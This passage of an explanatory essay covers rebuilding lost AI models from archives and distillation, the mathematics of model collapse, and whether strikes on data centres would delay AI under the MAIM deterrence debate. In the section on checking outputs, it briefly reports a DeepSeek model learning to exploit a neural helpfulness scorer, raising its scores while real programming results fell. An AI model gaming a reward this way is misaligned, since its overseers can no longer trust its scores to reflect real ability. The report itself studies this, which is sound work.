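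GPT-4 could outperform its teacher model because it had already learned most of what it needed in pre-training. If the large base model is also lost, the surviving sister model can generate practice problems and help select training texts, but the new model still needs its own pre-training to learn facts the sister model never stored.

An older checkpoint can also act as a teacher after retraining has damaged an ability. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, reported in 2025 that training a model on internal company documents lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the earlier version raised the score to 83%, and the model kept what it had learned from the documents.

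### An archive of past outputs

Customers of a closed model may have kept millions of its answers. If the developer deletes the model, these archives may be all that remains of it outside the company. If DeepSeek's 800,000 examples average 5,000 tokens, they take up about 16 gigabytes, a small fraction of the size of R1's weights file. Storing full probabilities for the same text would take 2,000 terabytes at K2-Horizon's 500 kilobytes per token.

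If only an archive of a model's outputs survives, developers cannot ask the model new questions or get its feedback on a student model's attempts, so on-policy distillation is impossible. The archive also covers only what people asked. A law firm's archive could help train a model to draft contracts in the old style, but it would contain little about chemistry.

Many archives also lack the reasoning behind the answers. Muennighoff and colleagues could train on Gemini's reasoning because Google's service returned it, but several developers show users only a summary. Terms of service may also be an obstacle, since OpenAI and some other companies forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models.

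An owner who expects to lose access to a model would do best to copy its weights. An owner who doesn't have the weights could still prepare a much better archive of outputs than one that builds up by chance. The s1 results suggest that this archive should contain answers to hard questions from many fields, with the complete reasoning if the service shows it. If the service also provides token probabilities, saving those of the ten most likely tokens at each position would take perhaps 60 bytes per token and keep much of the information that plain text loses.

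### Text that models have published

The model-written text on the web comes from many models, usually without a label. A developer could use it to teach a new model ordinary writing and programming, but not to reconstruct one particular model. The text would also be a poor source for reasoning skills, because people tend to publish a model's finished answers rather than the reasoning that led to them.

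Datasets that developers release on purpose are more useful. For example, if the language models that generated most of K2-Horizon's synthetic data disappeared, developers could still train a new model on that data.

### How repeated copying loses information

Training one student model on a teacher's outputs involves a single generation of copying. If no human text survived and each new model learned only from its predecessor, quality would decline from one generation to the next, and rare words and unusual facts would tend to disappear first. Researchers call this model collapse.

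The arithmetic is simplest with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

1. A program draws n random values from the current curve.
2. It fits a new curve by maximum likelihood, meaning that it chooses the curve under which those n values are most probable. The new centre is their average, and the new variance is their average squared distance from that centre.
3. It discards the values and repeats the process with the new curve.

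The values always lie a little closer to their own average than to the true centre, so the fitted variance tends to be too small:

expected variance after k generations = (1 − 1/n)^k × original variance

With n = 100, each generation loses 1% of the variance on average, so an average of about 37% remains after 100 generations (0.99^100). A few runs that retain much more raise this average, and in half of all runs less than about 13% remains. The centre also shifts, typically by 0.8 of the original standard deviation. With n = 10,000, about 99% of the variance would remain after 100 generations.

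Words disappear in a similar way. If a word occurs once in a text and a model writes a new text of the same length by sampling words at their original frequencies, there is a 37% chance that the new text won't contain the word, and the next model then can't learn it. For a word that occurs ten times, the chance is only 0.005%. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that the time until a word is forgotten grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original text. They concluded that forgetting takes a long time if the samples are large.

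Real language models can decline faster because they make other errors besides sampling errors. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text from the previous one. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval building with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original text in every round of training.

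Text-generation software often adds to the loss of variety by favouring likely words, which makes the text cleaner. If this removes 10% of the variance each time a new model is trained on the previous one's output, about 35% is left after ten generations, however large the samples are.

### What has to survive along with the outputs

Throwing away the old data at every step is an extreme assumption. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, added each generation's outputs to the original data instead of replacing it, and collapse no longer occurred. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they worked out the error after n generations. If E is the error of the first model, then

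error when new data replace the old = n × E

error when new data are added = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E

After 100 generations, the first formula gives 100 × E. The second gives 1.63 × E, and it never exceeds 1.65 × E.

Later work mostly supports this. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) cites several studies in which keeping the original data limited the error. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues arguing that predictions of severe collapse rest on strong assumptions. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites theoretical work in which stable training requires a non-negligible share of real data. This helps only if human data survive. Model-written text on today's web does little harm to a developer that still has older human text, but it would be a poor replacement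 if that human text were lost.

The other protection is to check the outputs and train only on those that pass. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of problems, and a check accepts 95% of the correct solutions and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions, it accepts 57 correct and 2 wrong, so 97% of the new training data is correct. The check adds information, so the student can become better than its teacher.

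DeepSeek used such checks to train R1. A program compared final answers in mathematics with known solutions and ran code against tests. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the team also generated several candidate answers and kept the best for fine-tuning. But a weak check can do harm. When DeepSeek used another neural network to score answers for helpfulness, the model learned to exploit that network. Its helpfulness scores rose while its results in programming contests fell.

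In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), Yi and colleagues analysed repeated training on synthetic data filtered by an imperfect checker. They found that filtering prevents collapse and improves the model at first, but in the long run the model moves towards the checker's judgments, including its mistakes. Filtering also cannot add information missing from the outputs. For example, a checker that rejects false statements about a rare disease still cannot supply a true one that no surviving text includes.

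A single rebuild from a good archive can succeed without human data or an outside check of correctness. The s1 model did so despite many wrong answers in its training data, because an open base model supplied the rest of its ability. A longer chain of rebuilds needs at least one of these protections to survive along with the outputs. Computers can check answers in programming and much of mathematics, but checking them in medicine or history takes experiments, records or people who know the subject. Anyone who archives a model's answers should therefore also save the questions, any known solutions and the test programs, which usually take up far less space than the answers.

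## Whether destroying data centres would set AI back

Destroying a data centre does not eliminate a finished model if its weights survive elsewhere. It may still stop the owner from training the next one, and some American authors want governments to use that possibility as a threat.

### A threat against projects in progress

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that nuclear powers threaten each other with. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental work. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the argument, which runs roughly as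 follows:

1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might develop weapons that overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrent.
2. The rivals could not rely on its promises, so they would regard the project as a threat to their existence.
3. They could sabotage it, because it would need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large data centres that are hard to hide, and most AI companies have weak security.
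4. If both sides expect such sabotage, neither gains much by rushing ahead, and both have a reason to negotiate limits and inspections.

*Superintelligence Strategy* mainly seeks to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. States would respond first with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks and physical strikes.

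MAIM therefore targets a project under way. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to delay the most dangerous kind of development for some years, until states can agree on a more stable, verifiable arrangement. They do not claim that an attack would remove the models a country already has. Spying could even spread copies of a rival's models, since a state that expects to fall behind has good reason to steal the weights.

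*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, separates a prediction from a recommendation in the proal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The prediction is that threats or sabotage will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The recommendation is that people should try to create a stable balance of such threats. Even if the recommendation is bad, a state might attack a rival's data centres, so the likely effect of an attack still matters.

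### What an attack would leave behind

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) checks the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence, including that the deterring state can detect a violation and has the means to carry out its threat. It concludes that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it, because the developer could resume from an earlier checkpoint, kept abroad if necessary.

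Hendrycks and Khoja's case rests mainly on hardware, which is harder to replace than files. It is unclear how much hardware an intelligence recursion would need. In a post that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. If 10,000 AIs each used a model like K2-Horizon-375B, at 200 conversations per eight-chip server, they would need only 50 servers. The true number could easily be ten times higher, because research agents read long files and would probably use larger models, but even 500 servers would fit into an ordinary data centre. An attacker would have a better chance of stopping the agents' experiments, which would need far more chips.

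Research insights also survive, in publications and in people's heads. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that better methods reduce the computing power needed for the same result 6-fold a year. If that rate holds, a country left with a tenth of its chips could do after 15 months what its full stock could do on the day of the attack. At 3-fold a year, it would take 25 months. Both figures assume that research continues at its old pace, which is doubtful with so few chips for experiments.

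Another objection is that a defender can spread its chips out. MIRI points out that a cyberattack would have to work on equipment of different makes, run by different companies, and that operators could limit the damage by switching off the power. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have affected. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the biggest data centres are too large and too hot to put underground easily. Protecting everything at once would also take time and money, so it would slow a developer down even if nobody attacked.

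An attacker also has trouble observing a rival's progress. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge. It was published in AI Frontiers, where Hendrycks is editor-in-chief. MIRI adds that the proposal is circular on this point, because the threat of attack is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections nobody can reliably tell when to carry out the threat.

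Even after a strike, the attacker would have to guess whether it had gained weeks or years. Satellites can show a burnt-out building, but they can't show how many chips its owner removed beforehand or whether somebody has the weights on a drive in another city.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also think a threat can work without a precise trigger. The United States has not said exactly which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has brought down its power grid. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a state would know that it had attacked a power grid but might not know that its AI research had gone far enough to provoke a response.

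Some critics dispute the premises about speed. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* summarises the first premise as the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt one state could get so far ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into a decisive one. David Abecassis, another critic, worries instead that a recursion might take only days or weeks, ending before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years.

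In a 2025 commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned whether the threat would deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is attacked, and so may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined state would still have to spend resources on protection, might choose less risky methods, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring warnings. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a policy, but they claim only that sabotage would slow such a state and influence its choices. In war games described in MIRI's essay, players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects, and progress slowed but never stopped, though the essay's author had seen only a few such games.

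MIRI would prefer to set limits at an earlier stage, on the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because both are easier to monitor. The drawback is that this would also delay useful AI.

### A rough estimate of the delay

Three numbers give a rough idea of how long an attack would delay a project:

- R is the time it takes to replace whichever lost input takes longest, such as chips, buildings or a grid connection.
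- s is the project's speed in the meantime, as a share of its old speed, once the owner has redirected spare chips to it.
- W is the work that was still left, in months at the old speed.

Until the replacements arrive, the project loses a share 1 − s of every month:

delay ≈ (1 − s) × R

If the project finishes on the remaining chips before the replacements arrive, the delay is instead W/s − W. The delay is therefore the smaller of the two results. All numbers in the table below are illustrative.

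| What is lost | R | s | W | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site of a developer with several | 18 months | 80% | 3 months | 3 weeks |
| The only site a developer has | 18 months | 0% | 3 months | 18 months |
| 90% of a country's AI chips | 24 months | 50% | 24 months | 12 months |
| The same, but the country cannot import chips | 60 months | 50% | 24 months | 24 months |
| World chip production, for a project that has enough chips | 60 months | 100% | 24 months | None |
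| World chip production, for a project that needs many more | 60 months | 22% | 60 months | 47 months |

In the first two cases, an attack destroys the site where a model has three months of training left. A developer with several sites can move the run to another one and give it 80% of its old computing power by serving fewer customers. It also has to repeat any training whose results it had not yet copied to another site. A developer with no other site has to wait for a new data centre. We guess that this would take eighteen months, which is plausible in peacetime. Work on Stargate UAE, a large AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, began in 2025, and the first part was due to open in 2026.

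In the third case, the leading project had been using 20% of the country's chips. The government gives it all of the surviving 10%, so it continues at half speed. The slowdown depends on the project's original share. A project that had used only 10% of the chips would lose no speed, while hospitals, companies and everyone else would have no chips left. One that had used 50% would drop to 20% of its old speed and finish 19 months late.

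Chips may not take the longest to replace. Suppose that the country's total computing power had been growing 2.5-fold a year and that deliveries continue as planned. If the original stock is 1 and the attack destroys 0.9, the stock is back at 1 when

2.5ᵗ − 0.9 = 1

which gives t = 0.7 years, or about eight months. By then the country might have the chips but no buildings or power lines for them, which is why the table uses 24 months. If export controls prevent the country from buying chips, as they largely do for Russia, the wait could be much longer. The project then finishes on the surviving chips, two years late.

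If world chip production stopped, existing chips would keep working, so a project that already had enough of them would not be delayed. But suppose another project had expected its number of chips to double every year. Over the five years it takes to rebuild the factories, it would have had nine times its present number on average, so its existing chips would supply 11% of the computing it had planned. Taking over an equal number of chips from customer services would raise this to 22%. The project would then complete about 13 months' worth of its planned computing in five years, a delay of 47 months. The real delay would probably be longer, because chips wear out and the new factories would start from today's output rather than the output planned for five years later.

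Destroying factories therefore does the most harm to projects that are still years from completion. It does little harm to a project that is nearly finished, which is when a rival would have the clearest evidence of danger. An attacker could restart the wait by striking each site after it is rebuilt, but each strike would add to the risk of a wider war.

The estimate doesn't account for the deaths of experienced staff, whose unwritten knowledge may take years to replace, or for better methods, which shorten the remaining work. It also doesn't apply to finished models, which can return to service as quickly as Yandex's assistant did.

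### Spreading out and digging in

The strikes of 2026 have already changed at least one large project. The United Arab Emirates had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus on a single site of 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported on 11 September that the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were also considering building some underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Other likely measures included drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and additional backup power and cooling.

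In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase, as a potential target. The video included a map of where the site was supposedly being built. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near an air base that hosts American troops and had already been attacked by Iran.

The new plan was not final. Reuters relied on six anonymous sources and could not determine how far the decisions had progressed or what they would cost. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was going ahead as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details for security. The first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, was expected to stay where it was, with added protection from air attack.

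If the planners divided 5 gigawatts equally among 20 sites, one successful strike would remove 5% of the capacity, and an attacker would have to hit 18 sites to destroy 90%. But each site would still be about six times as large as the Yandex data centre in Vladimir that drones shut down. The defender would also need air defences in 20 places. Developers have shown that training can continue across distant sites, though so far only with fairly small models.

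Burying a data centre protects the chips better than it protects their power and cooling. All the electricity the chips use turns into heat, which has to be carried outside. Removing 1 gigawatt of heat by evaporation alone takes about 36,000 tonnes of water a day, so a buried cluster of that size would still need large pipes, fans or cooling towers outside. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), damage to cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a whole cluster offline, and burial, jamming and air defences are costly and probably would not reliably stop a sustained attack by swarms of cheap drones. Burial could still spare the owner from having to replace the chips, which would be a much larger loss than the transformers.

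A cheaper option is to train models somewhere safer. Services that answer users in real time respond faster when they are near those users, but training can happen almost anywhere with enough power. A developer could keep only its user-facing services in a risky region and put its training clusters and spare copies of the weights in a safer one.

Data centres in the Gulf may be attacked again. In October 2026 Iran's security chief threatened data centres and undersea cables if fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. AWS has promised to replace its damaged equipment, but neither it nor its competitors in the region can guarantee customers that such disruptions won't happen again. In Russia, a few days after Yandex was hit, Ukraine also struck a data centre that the country's largest bank, Sberbank, was still building.

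Some strategists would make resilience the main policy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient to attack without slowing its progress. They draw on the Cold War, when developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry reduced the temptation to strike first. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

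Hardening data centres conflicts with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which works only if each side's AI projects remain vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their AI development in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. But a country that moves its chips into a mountain to protect the AI services its hospitals and banks use from drone attacks would look much the same from outside as one hiding a superintelligence project. Inspections could show the difference if both sides agreed to them.

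### Whether digital information can last indefinitely

*AGI and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) considers whether advanced AI could let an institution keep the same values and goals for millions of years. It argues in part that an institution can make the chance of losing digital information extremely small by keeping several copies, comparing them regularly and replacing any that have errors. The paper is about preserving descriptions of values and the minds of future AI systems, but the same reasoning applies to a weights file.

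Keeping several copies protects information well as long as the copies fail independently. If each of five copies has a 1% chance of being lost per year, and somebody replaces lost copies within a week, the information lasts about 600 trillion years on average. But if all five also share a one-in-10,000 chance per year of being destroyed together, the average falls to about 10,000 years. For the information to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk of losing every copy, from all causes combined, can be no more than 0.7 in a million per year.

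Such a low risk depends first on maintained hardware. If storage media last ten years, the institution has to move the information to new media 100,000 times in a million years. If each move has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining every copy, the total chance of losing the information is about 10%. Long-lived media such as glass would reduce the number of moves, but the institution would still have to keep building readers and processors so that people could use the file.

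Someone also has to keep making the copies. A few universities and religious institutions have lasted about a thousand years or more, but most companies have much shorter lives. Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems to do this work. Unlike human staff, these systems would not age, and an institution run by them could consult a stored original if it suspected that later versions had drifted from its goals. They would have to be able to run the institution and its supply of hardware without human help. Today, model weights depend on people to pay for storage, replace drives and remember why the files matter.

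The argument also assumes, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge, that nobody powerful enough to destroy all the copies tries to. They expect the institution to last for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. In a conflict between those powers, an attacker would look for all the copies, so extra copies would help only if the attacker could not find or reach some of them.

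An open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded meets that condition without any such institution, but it will last only as long as enough people find it worth copying.
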